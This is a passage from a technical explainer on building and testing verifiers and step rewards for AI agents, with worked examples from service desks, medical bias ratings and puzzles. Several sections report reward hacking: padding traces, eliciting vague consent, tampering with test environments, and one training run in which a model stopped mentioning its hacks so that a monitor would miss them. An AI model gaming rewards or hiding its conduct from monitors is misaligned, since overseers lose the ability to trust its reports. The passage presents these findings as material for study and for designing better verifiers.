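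None of these experiments includes an outcome verifier that writes a critique, the kind that did best in the multi-domain study. Such a verifier is the sensible default for choosing among finished answers, because it needs no step labels and has the broadest evidence behind it. Tasks that require following a policy still need step checks, because an agent can reach a good outcome despite skipping a required lookup, and a verifier has to stop a wrong refund before it happens.

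### What a learned verifier can guarantee

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study the problem mathematically in *Verify to Amplify*. Their learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which is always right, but it doesn't know which. It receives traces one at a time, in any order, and predicts the first wrong step in each. After each prediction, an expert reveals the true answer.

If false passes and false blocks count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Every mistake rules out at least half of them, so with n candidates

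mistakes ≤ log₂ n

With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. If it must never pass a wrong step, it has to reject every step that any remaining candidate rejects, and it may make as many as 1,023 mistakes (n − 1 for n candidates).

Suppose that exactly one of an airline's 1,024 fare codes forbids refunds, and the verifier starts without that information. To be certain of never allowing a forbidden refund, it has to refuse each code until the expert clears it, which can mean 1,023 false blocks. If one false pass is permitted, the verifier can allow every refund until it meets the forbidden code, and that one mistake identifies the code. Balcan and colleagues define a measure that gives the smallest achievable number of mistakes for any class of verifiers and any permitted number of false passes. In some classes, permitting one more false pass prevents a huge number of false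 blocks, so a team should decide before training how many false passes it can tolerate.

They also prove that a learned verifier can make a weak model much more reliable. A model that gets each step right half the time completes ten steps correctly in only one attempt out of 1,024. If a good verifier filters each step and asks for another whenever it objects, the model needs only a few attempts per step. The combined system returns either a full trace or "I don't know", with

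chance of a wrong trace ≤ e_pass

chance of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − g) + e_block + e_pass + d

Here g is the share of tasks on which the model always has a reasonable chance of finding a correct next step, e_pass and e_block are bounds that depend on how many false passes and false blocks the verifier can make while it learns, and d is a small allowance for bad luck. The verifier can't help with tasks outside that share, because it only filters the steps the model proposes.

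The amount of data needed depends on where the training traces come from. Balcan and colleagues compare two sources for one class of verifiers with complexity v, trained on m examples. If the learner trains on traces produced while it does the checking itself, its false-pass rate e_pass shrinks in proportion to 1/m and its false-block rate e_block in proportion to v/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With v = 100 and m = 10,000, these ratios are 0.01% and 1%. If it trains only on traces recorded with a perfect verifier, either e_pass shrinks no faster than v/m or e_block doesn't shrink at all.

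The recordings contain no cases where a good step is rejected, because a perfect verifier never rejects one. A learned verifier sometimes will, and the model may then respond in ways the recordings don't cover. For example, an airline agent whose valid booking is blocked might retry with a different payment method. Training data should therefore include conversations in which the current verifier was running, including those where it made mistakes.

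These guarantees assume that some candidate verifier is perfect, that the expert's labels are always right, and that the task and the earlier steps contain enough information to judge the next one. The second assumption fails when physicians disagree about 15% of steps, and the third can fail when a customer lies about how he paid. The results describe how fast errors shrink, but not how many examples a particular neural network needs. A team can estimate that number only by training on growing portions of its own labels and measuring false passes and false blocks on held-out cases.

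## Using step checks as rewards in training

A verifier that scores steps can also help train the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes a bonus for looking up an order before cancelling it, the agent can learn to do this routinely. The company then gets the benefit without running a slow verifier on every call.

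But a trained agent can still skip the payment method lookup, while code that withholds the refund until the lookup is done enforces it every time. At a desk that handles 10,000 refunds a month, an agent that does the lookup in 99% of cases would still send out 100 unchecked refunds. When the policy changes, an engineer can edit the blocking code in an afternoon, but the agent may need another round of training.

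Training also makes a verifier's mistakes more harmful. Suppose a verifier accepts "fine, whatever" as consent to a charge. If it is used only to block calls, it wrongly passes the few conversations in which a customer says that. But if it supplies the reward, the agent may learn to ask for consent in ways that produce vague answers, because those get the same reward as a clear yes. This is called reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

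### How the score reaches the model

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If eight attempts at a flight cancellation all end in the right database state, but only three looked up the booking date, an outcome reward alone gives all eight a score of 1, and the model learns nothing from them. If the lookup adds 0.2 to the score, the three attempts that included it have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five have an advantage of −0.77.

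Because of the division, a bonus of 0.02 would give exactly the same advantages. So when the outcomes are tied, even a small difference in reward is enough to teach a step, whether it comes from a correct bonus or an error in the verifier.

Outcome rewards also teach nothing when every attempt fails. *SEVA* (2026), which describes training a model to check whether a source supports a claim, reports that an all-or-nothing reward left almost no learning signal. Its replacement is a weighted sum of several scores. For an agent, such a sum can take this form:

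R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_T s_T + w_out × outcome

Here s₁ to s_T are the scores of the T steps, the outcome is 1 if the final result is right and 0 otherwise, and the weights w set how much each term counts.

If step rewards are simply added to the outcome reward, an agent can score more by taking extra valid steps than by completing the task. Suppose each valid step earns 0.2 and a correct outcome earns 1. An agent that confirms the customer's identity, looks up the order, gets the customer's approval and cancels the order scores 4 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.8. An agent that makes ten valid lookups and never cancels anything scores 2.0.

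Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length but lets an agent dilute a mistake. If it proceeds without the yes, two of its three steps are valid, for an average of 0.67. Adding seven needless lookups makes nine of ten steps valid and raises the average to 0.9. Another remedy is to reward steps only when the outcome is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for code, Posterior GRPO, that rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct. This rule would reduce the ten-lookup score to zero. But with the plain sum, a successful agent could add six lookups to the four necessary steps and raise its score from 1.8 to 3.0. It is safer to list the required steps and reward each one once, if somebody can write the list.

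### A domain with a written decision procedure

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical trials, gives its reviewers a list of checks for rating each trial's risk of bias, the danger that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) used this task to train a model with what they call verifiable process reward models. A program sets the reward by comparing each step with a reference answer, so despite the name, no trained model does the scoring.

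The task covers nine kinds of bias. For each, the model answers three or four fixed questions, choosing from two to four permitted answers, and then rates the risk as low, moderate or high. A published procedure turns the answers into the rating. For bias in how a trial assigned patients to treatments, it amounts to this:

```python
def randomisation_risk(a):
    if a["report"] == "not_reported":
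        return "moderate"
    if a["method"] == "non_random":
        return "high"
    if a["sequence"] == "predictable":
        return "moderate"
    if a["baseline_imbalance"] == "likely":
        return "high"
    return "low"
```

One trial in the data tested stem cell transplants for Crohn's disease. According to its reference answers, the paper reported its method, a computer generated a random sequence, nobody could predict the sequence, and the groups were similar at the start. The rating is therefore low.

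At each step, the model receives one weighted score for producing the expected question and another for answering it correctly. It receives a further reward if the final rating is correct. Padding the trace with extra steps doesn't increase the reward, because each position has one expected question and an extra step matches none of them.

Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,400 examples, each pairing a trial with a type of bias. The table gives accuracy on three test sets.

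| | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 32.9% | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| Best larger model, prompted only | 68.4% | 59.5% | 52.5% |
| Trained on outcomes | 81.5% | 63.1% | 56.8% |
| Trained on steps and outcomes | 87.9% | 65.2% | 60.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. The step rewards added 6.4 points on CochraneForest, which is closely related to most of the training data. They added 2.1 points on the second set, a gain small enough to be due to chance. They added 3.9 points on the third set, which had no counterpart in training, so this result is the best guide to performance on new material.

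On CochraneForest, adding step rewards from a model to the outcome reward gave lower accuracy than using the outcome reward alone. Accuracy was 81.5% with only the outcome reward, 78.2% when the open model GPT-OSS also judged the steps, and 76.8% when MedPRM, a process reward model for medicine, judged them instead. The paper's text describes the model-judged rewards as a substantial improvement on outcome-only training, which contradicts its own figures. The comparison covers only two judges and one task, so a stronger judge might still do better.

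In the same experiment, rewarding the model only for the outcome and for asking the right questions in order gave 83.1%, so most of the gain from step rewards came from checking the answers to those questions. Without the outcome reward, even the full set of step rewards gave only 40.2%.

After training with GRPO, the model's rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the best of three larger prompted models. The short program above would eliminate the remaining mismatches if it computed the rating from the model's answers at run time.

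### Why this domain suited code

Before any training began, Cochrane's reviewers had produced a fixed set of questions, a procedure for combining the answers, and expert ratings of thousands of trials. The evidence is in a published paper, which doesn't change during the task as a customer's account of events can. A refund policy provides rules, but it rarely comes with expert-rated cases or evidence that stays fixed.

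Code still could not read the papers. The existing ratings supplied the correct outcomes, but nobody had recorded the answer to every question in this form. Pronesti and colleagues showed the open model Llama 3.1 405B the correct rating and had it write those answers. Two master's students then checked 20 of the traces and found 96.7% of the answers right. The reference answers can therefore be wrong, and a model shown the rating may produce answers that justify it.

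The paper also proves that training pushes towards correct traces and away from incorrect ones, provided that correct traces earn higher rewards on average. The proof assumes this condition and therefore cannot show that a particular reward is safe. The assumption can fail with the ten-lookup trace, for example.

### Turning a puzzle solver into a verifier

Some environments can supply reference answers without a language model. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained agents on three puzzles that ordinary programs can solve or play well:

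- In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. A search program finds the shortest solutions, and any move that begins one of them counts as a good move.
- In Sudoku, the program knows the solution and prefers the cells that the current numbers determine most tightly.
- In Minesweeper, the program lists every arrangement of mines consistent with the visible numbers and works out the chance of a mine in each cell. It prefers cells that are certainly safe or certainly mined, and otherwise the least risky guess.

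A preferred move earns +1. An illegal move earns −1, as does a legal but wrong number in Sudoku. Other legal moves earn 0. At each position, the model proposes four moves and the program scores each one. The game continues from one of the best, but training uses all four scores unless they are equal.

The Minesweeper program doesn't use the hidden positions of the mines. If the model guesses when a certainly safe cell is available, the guess earns 0 even if it avoids a mine. An outcome reward would give credit for a lucky guess, as it does for an unchecked cancellation that turns out to be allowed.

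The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved new puzzles without help from the program. VinePPO, one of the comparison methods, scores steps by rollouts, here with three continuations per position.

| | Untrained | Outcome reward | VinePPO | Solver's step rewards | The solver itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 0% | 80.6% | 100% |
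| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32.6% | 78.6% |

The methods used different amounts of computation, but the gaps between their results are large. Rollouts probably gave little information here because the untrained model almost never finished a puzzle. Even after training with a reliable verifier, the Sokoban agent failed more than 70% of the time without it.

Training on puzzles with step checks also helped modestly on unrelated tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained another version of the model on mathematics and all three puzzles. It averaged 52.8% over seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 51.3% when the puzzles gave only outcome rewards and 49.3% with mathematics alone. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, it succeeded in 16.1% of attempts, compared with 11.0% with outcome rewards and 11.6% with mathematics alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, its partial-credit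 score was 42.0%, up from 32.8% with outcome rewards, but it completed only 1.3% of the purchases exactly as requested, far too few for use with real customers.

### Step rewards on the service desk

A search program can't list the right next moves in a conversation about a refund, so for τ²-bench, Yuan and colleagues had a stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, supply reference actions at each point in the conversation. A program rewarded the agent's tool calls if they exactly matched the reference actions, and a second check compared the meaning of the agent's messages with the reference. They trained the agent, Qwen3-8B, only on airline and retail tasks.

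| | Airline, new tasks | Retail, new tasks | Telecom, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.1% / 13.0% | 41.5% / 20.8% | 20.2% / 7.0% |
| Outcome reward | 34.8% / 17.4% | 43.4% / 28.3% | 13.5% / 0% |
| Step rewards from the stronger model | 46.4% / 30.4% | 55.3% / 32.1% | 22.5% / 4.4% |

Step rewards helped the agent on new tasks under the two policies it had practised. They made little difference under the telecom policy, which it had not practised. The average there rose by about two points, but the number of tasks solved in all three trials fell from eight to five. Outcome training made the agent clearly worse in telecom. A company with a different policy will therefore probably need to train the agent on its own procedures.

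These scores don't show whether the agent learned to follow the rules. The reward measured agreement with the stronger model, so if that model skipped a required lookup, the agent earned a reward for skipping it too. The step-trained agent also received guidance that the outcome-trained one lacked. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether imitating the stronger model's actions would have worked as well.

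The results with a language model also look better here than in the medical experiment. One difference is that DeepSeek, the stronger model, proposed actions and a program checked whether the trained model's actions matched them, while the medical judges graded answers the trained model had written. Matching leaves less room for persuasive wording to affect the reward, at least for tool calls, but it can deny reward to a valid action that DeepSeek didn't propose.

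### When scores rise and quality falls

Errors in the verifier reduce what the agent learns even if they are random. Yuan and colleagues deliberately swapped the +1 and 0 rewards for a share of the legal moves in Sokoban. When they did this for 20% of the legal moves, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. At 40%, it was 16.8%, so the damage did not grow steadily with the error rate.

Consistent errors are more dangerous, because the model can learn to rely on them. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that when training maximised the sum of a process reward model's step scores, those scores rose while the outcome verifier's scores stayed flat, so the step scores alone would have misleadingly suggested improvement. VeriGate uses step scores to add information where the outcome verifier gives little, without letting them override it.

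The same thing happens with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies to a piece of work. *Rubric Dropout*, published in September 2026 by Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, describes training in which the judge's scores kept rising while the true quality of the work declined. It proposes a one-line change inspired by dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The equivalent for a rubric would be to leave out random criteria each time, which reduces the reward for exploiting one badly worded criterion.

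Scale Labs presents random omission as a way to reduce the problem with almost no overhead. That makes it worth trying, but it cannot add a criterion the rubric lacks. For example, if no item covers the summary before a booking, training doesn't reward the agent for giving one. Nor does it correct a judge that accepts the agent's unsupported claims, because that error affects every item that depends on those claims. Someone still has to compare the rising score with a measure of quality that the training doesn't use.

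An agent that loses a point for each forbidden call and gains nothing for completing permitted ones does best by never changing anything. A verifier that often blocks legitimate changes has a similar effect, even when good outcomes earn a reward, because it makes attempting those changes risky. The training tasks therefore need many requests that the agent should fulfil, and the reward for fulfilling them has to outweigh occasional false blocks.

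### Actions and written reasoning

An agent's tool calls and messages affect the customer, but its written reasoning usually doesn't. Developers read that reasoning to learn why the agent acted as it did and to catch misconduct. An accident at Google suggests that it is unwise to penalise bad intentions in the reasoning as well.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and did not produce any released model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.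 The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start became 1,260 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while those it did mention fell only from 888 to about 801. On that assumption, the 61% drop mostly reflects a change in vocabulary, and a monitor that searched for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

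In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning, rather than training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues' puzzle rewards avoid this pressure because the program scores only the move, not what the model wrote before it. The medical rewards do apply to text inside the reasoning, but they compare specific answers about a trial with reference answers, so the model loses points if it leaves an answer out. Under the penalty in Google's run, the model could most easily improve its score by leaving something out. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions a framework for deciding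 when developers can train on written reasoning without making it much harder to understand, so its researchers don't treat all such training as equally harmful.

For a service desk agent, it is safer to base rewards on the tool log and the messages to the customer than on the written reasoning. If the agent writes in its reasoning that it will skip the lookup because the customer seems sure of the booking date, training should penalize the missing lookup but not the sentence admitting to it.

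## Testing a verifier before relying on it

Before a company lets a verifier block refunds or supply training rewards, it should find out how often the verifier is wrong. The test needs traces of both correct and incorrect work, because a verifier that accepts everything makes no mistakes on correct traces. It goes as follows:

1. Collect traces. Recorded conversations, like those Yu and colleagues replayed to find a reversed rule, supply realistic cases. Deliberately altered ones supply mistakes too rare to turn up in a small sample.
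2. Have people who know the work label each trace before they see the verifier's verdict.
3. If the verifier checks single steps, cut each trace just before the step in question, so that the verifier gets only the information it would have had at the time.
4. Run the verifier. Count false passes as a share of the wrong steps and false blocks as a share of the right ones, and count missing verdicts separately.
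5. Correct the overall agreement for chance.
6. Repeat the test on traces that nobody used while fixing the verifier.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose a team has 100 refund calls, of which 80 follow the policy and 20 break it. It tries three invented verifiers:

| | Wrong calls passed (of 20) | Right calls blocked (of 80) | Verdicts that match the label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
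| Passes everything | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Verifier A | 4 | 8 | 88% | 0.65 |
| Verifier B | 8 | 2 | 90% | 0.65 |

A verifier that passes everything gets 80% without reading a single call. Cohen's kappa removes this advantage by comparing the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)

Here p_V is the share of calls the verifier passes, and p_L is the share labeled as right. Verifier A passes 76 of the 100 calls, so p_e = 0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.656, and κ = (0.88 − 0.656) ÷ (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

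Verifiers A and B have the same kappa, but B passes twice as many forbidden refunds. False passes and false blocks rarely do equal harm, so their separate rates matter more than kappa when a team chooses between verifiers.

Everyday traffic also contains a smaller share of violations than a test set like this one. If 20 of every 1,000 refunds break the policy, verifier A will stop 16 of them along with 98 legitimate refunds, so about six in seven of its blocks will be mistakes. Small test sets also leave the false-pass rate uncertain. If a verifier makes no false passes on n wrong calls, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n. That limit is 15% with 20 wrong calls, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

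### When people disagree

The labels used to test a verifier are uncertain. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a Microsoft system that prompts a model to judge finished web tasks. It gives one verdict on the outcome, meaning whether the user got what they asked for, and another on the process, meaning how well the agent carried out the work. On 106 traces labelled by outside annotators, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on the outcome and only 0.36 to 0.45 on the process. The verifier agreed with them about as much, at 0.58 on the outcome and 0.43 on the process, so a better verifier might not score any higher against these labels.

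The annotators judged each trace on their own before reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. They then changed about 17% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure, after seeing in the verifier's output a failure they had missed. Some annotators may have just deferred to the verifier. If a team labels traces blind and then reviews the disagreements, it can correct real oversights and still keep the independent labels.

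Rosset and colleagues also measured the effect of putting a newer model inside WebVoyager's judge, an older verifier for web tasks, using 140 traces from their own team. A false rejection, the counterpart of a false block, occurs when the verifier marks a successful attempt as failed.

| Verifier | False passes | False rejections | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
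| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

The newer model made far fewer false passes but rejected almost twice as much good work. A team that upgrades the model in a verifier should therefore measure both error rates again. The Universal Verifier's 1% also somewhat overstates its accuracy, because its designers refined it on these 140 traces. On the outside annotators' traces, its false-pass rate was 8% and its false-rejection rate was 31%.

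### Generating verifiers without seeing a solution

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests verifier programs written by a language model, measuring their agreement with the official verdicts of established benchmarks. These verifiers judge finished attempts, not single steps. On τ²-bench, each one receives the whole conversation and the state of the database before and after it. The results therefore don't show how well such a verifier would judge a single tool call from an incomplete trace, when it could still prevent a mistaken refund.

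For each task, a coding agent receives the task description, the list of tools and the initial database, and writes a short Python program. The agent has no access to a reference solution, the benchmark's tests or any attempt at the task. This restriction is realistic because most new tasks come without a solution. On τ²-bench, however, the task description includes the author's note on what the task is meant to test, and everyday work would not come with such a note.

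Veritas adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent. One is a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, with an instruction on which evidence takes priority. If the database can show whether something happened, the verifier must rely on it over anything in the conversation. For example, an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking when the booking record is unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a banking task in which the agent must verify a customer's identity and log the verification. They deleted the logging call and its result from a correct trace. Plain OpenCode's verifier accepted the altered trace because it still showed the customer giving her date of birth. The Veritas verifier looked for a new record in the verification history, found none and rejected the trace. The verifier still has to read the trace for anything the database doesn't record,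 such as whether the agent searched the bank's guidance.

The second addition is a library of 19,603 rules that tasks often leave unstated. Most concern finance and law, 698 concern banking, and 77 come from τ²-bench airline tasks that were not part of the test. The coding agent searches the library and uses only the rules that fit the task.

In one airline task, a silver member books a basic economy flight and wants all the free bags she is allowed. Plain Claude Code looked through the existing basic economy reservations, found no bags on any of them, and wrote a verifier that rejected the correct booking, which had one bag. With Veritas's additions, Claude Code found a library rule that gives silver members two bags in ordinary economy, and correctly guessed that basic economy allows one fewer. The airline policy states the allowance, but the coding agent never received it. A company that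 has a written policy should give it to the verifier's author so that the author doesn't have to guess.

The third addition is nine principles for writing the code, including checking results instead of methods, failing an attempt that does nothing, and using the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong. For example, a verifier should check the type of an error message instead of its exact wording. Removing the principles lowered kappa on τ²-bench the most, from 0.79 to 0.25, because the coding agent used its extra information to add checks that correct attempts failed. Without the library, kappa fell to 0.47, and without the evidence list, it fell to 0.73.

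### Certifying the test cases

An official verdict is useful as a label only if the verifier is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the benchmarks' own verifiers on attempts whose correctness they already knew. A verifier must pass the reference solution and any equivalent that adds something harmless, such as an extra lookup. It must fail an attempt that does nothing and a near-miss that lacks one required step or has one argument slightly wrong. Deleting a check from the verifier should change the verdict on at least one attempt, and repeated runs should give the same verdicts. People settle any mismatch by hand.

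The official τ²-bench verifier passed testing on only 89 of the 146 airline and banking tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses on those tasks. The remaining 24 are airline tasks that require no change to the database, and on 23 of them an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

The same method works for a verifier of single steps. A test set for the retail refund rules could start with these traces, each cut just before the call that triggers the refund:

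| Trace | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent looked up a cancelled order and refunds the card that paid for it | Pass |
| The same, with an extra lookup of another order | Pass |
| The same, but the refund goes to the customer's other card | Block |
| The same, with the order lookup removed | Block |
| The customer wrongly claims to have paid by gift card, and the refund goes there | Block |
| The customer returns a delivered order and wants the refund on an existing gift card | Pass |

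A team can then delete one line of the refund check at a time to find what the traces don't cover. If deleting a line changes no verdict, none of the traces test that line. Altered traces can't include every mistake agents make, so the team also needs real traces with step labels, like those Fan and colleagues collected.

### How well the generated verifiers agreed

Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven plain coding agents, all running the same open model, GLM-5.2. On τ²-bench they used 58 certified tasks, most of them in banking, and 166 attempts. Each attempt was an agent's run, the same run without its last database change, or an empty run. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real bugs, and in the other two benchmarks they do command-line tasks in general computing and in science. When calculating kappa, the researchers counted a missing verdict as an error.

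| Benchmark | Veritas | Best plain coding agent | Worst plain coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 (Claude Code) | 0.16 (Gemini CLI) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 (pi) | 0.40 (Gemini CLI) |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 (Codex CLI) | −0.04 (Terminus 2) |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 (OpenCode) | −0.20 (pi) |

The range from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench shows how much the software around a model affects the verifiers it writes. Veritas's lead over Claude Code is much less certain. Each result comes from one run, and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.08, which is more than Veritas's lead there. Zhang and colleagues also designed Veritas partly on these τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks. They did not use the other two benchmarks in the design, so those are a fairer test, and Veritas led on both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol as the model, though, Codex CLI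 did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could report a comparison.

Some verifiers score low because they don't always return a verdict. On Terminal-Bench, pi was the most accurate coding agent when it gave a verdict, but it gave none for 67 of its 189 attempts, which left it with a kappa of 0.05.

When the generated verifiers gave a verdict, they erred mainly by rejecting correct work. Veritas left only seven Terminal-Bench attempts without a verdict, but it accepted just 45% of the reference solutions. It rejected 97% of the empty attempts and 89% of the incomplete or corrupted ones that the official tests had failed. A company that used such verifiers to block calls would stop much legitimate work, and an agent trained on their verdicts would often lose reward for doing the task correctly.

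The score also depends on how subtle the wrong attempts are. In one Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to predict which positions in a protein have a certain feature. Two other coding agents guessed the answer and wrote verifiers that rejected the reference solution. The Veritas verifiers checked only the format and whether each position held the right amino acid, and they judged all seven attempts correctly. But none of the wrong attempts was a well-formed answer with plausible but wrong positions. These verifiers could easily have accepted such an answer.

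### Flaws in verifiers written by experts

Official verifiers are often faulty even when experts wrote or reviewed them. SWE-bench takes its tests from the programmers who fixed each bug. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In one task, the tests required a deprecation warning with exact wording that wasn't in the bug report. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for this or other reasons. An objection from any one of a task's three reviewers was enough to remove it, so these figures probably overstate the problem.

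The 500 tasks that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, but some still had faulty tests. Zhang and colleagues cite later work that found 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently and found more faulty tests. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision marked 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others accepted incomplete fixes.

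The attempts an audit examines partly determine whether it finds a verifier too strict or too lenient. Zhang and colleagues mostly altered correct solutions to make them worse, and found that official verifiers were usually too lenient. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks, the checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with a block of changes missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined only attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, so it could find only excessive strictness and broken tasks. Of 150 failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong. One task required the agent to report a battery's charge on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

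*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check of the test scripts in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Reviewers found no mistakes among the attempts the scripts had passed, but among those the scripts had failed, one annotator found 37 that had succeeded and another found 35. The scripts therefore err towards strictness, at least for the agents in the study.

An agent may also be able to tamper with the verifier. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on three programming benchmarks, because the tests ran in an environment the agent could modify. A service desk faces a similar risk if its agent can write to the records the refund check reads.

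### One wrong number in a perfect document

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (September 2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI had coding models write 603 verifiers for computer tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering. All 603 gave the reference answers full marks. As a simple test, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. The verifiers passed all 38 corrupted documents.

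In 25 of 38 cases, the verifier missed the error and gave full marks. In the other 13, one item in the verifier caught it, but the final score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7% because it was a weighted average of many items. The researchers recommend a hard gate, which fails the whole document if a crucial fact is wrong, regardless of the other items. Without one, an agent that sends a refund to the wrong card could score 90% for being polite and confirming the order number.

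Scale's verifiers were too lenient, while Zhang and colleagues found theirs too strict. This is likely because Scale checked its verifiers against reference answers, which can show that a verifier rejects correct work but not that it accepts mistakes.

Scale's model judge also gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0, 0.125 and 0.175. It gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the judge's input had dropped the charts. After Scale added a vision model to read them, the score rose to 0.98. Running a judge several times on the same trace and reading the input it receives would reveal both faults before anyone relied on its scores.

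Scale also reports that its coded verifiers and its judge agreed on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This is weak evidence that the verifiers work, because a verifier that passes everything would score 100% on those items. The items the judge had failed would have been a harder test.

### When an imperfect step verifier helps

Error rates from recorded traces leave out what the agent does after a block. A correct block may not fix the problem, and a false one may push an agent that was following the policy into a mistake. Bhat and colleagues model this for interwhen with a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the trace either complies with the policy or violates it, and six probabilities determine what happens next:

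| Symbol | Probability that |
|---|---|
| δ | a compliant agent breaks a rule at the next step, without feedback |
| γ | an agent in violation recovers at the next step, without feedback |
| β | the verifier flags a violation |
| β′ | the verifier leaves a compliant step alone |
| φ_fix | the agent becomes compliant after a correct flag |
| φ_safe | the agent stays compliant after a false flag |

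The false-pass rate is 1 − β and the false-block rate is 1 − β′. With the verifier running, a compliant agent stays compliant with probability a, and one in violation recovers with probability b:

a = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

b = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

Over a long task, the share of steps at which the agent is compliant settles at

without the verifier: γ ÷ (δ + γ)

with the verifier: b ÷ (1 − a + b)

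Take an agent with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. Without a verifier, its long-run compliance is 0.1 ÷ 0.15, or 67%. Now add a verifier that catches 80% of violations (β = 0.8) and feedback that fixes 60% of those it catches (φ_fix = 0.6). Then b = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The result depends on the false blocks:

| | Few false blocks, mostly harmless | Many false blocks, mostly harmful |
|---|---|---|
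| β′ | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| φ_safe | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.9425 | 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69 |
| Long-run compliance | 0.5 ÷ 0.5575 = 90% | 0.5 ÷ 0.81 = 62% |

Both verifiers catch the same share of violations, but the one with many harmful false blocks leaves the agent worse off than having no verifier. If φ_safe stays at 0.3, the verifier helps only while it flags fewer than about 31% of compliant steps. If φ_safe is 0.8, the verifier would raise compliance to 71% even if it flagged every compliant step. But the model covers only compliance, and an agent blocked at every step would rarely finish anything.

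A verifier can also help in the long run but not at first. If both agents start out compliant, the one with the better verifier is compliant after one step with probability 94.25%, compared with 95% for the agent alone. It moves ahead at the second step. Bhat and colleagues prove that a verifier never lowers compliance at any length of task under three conditions:

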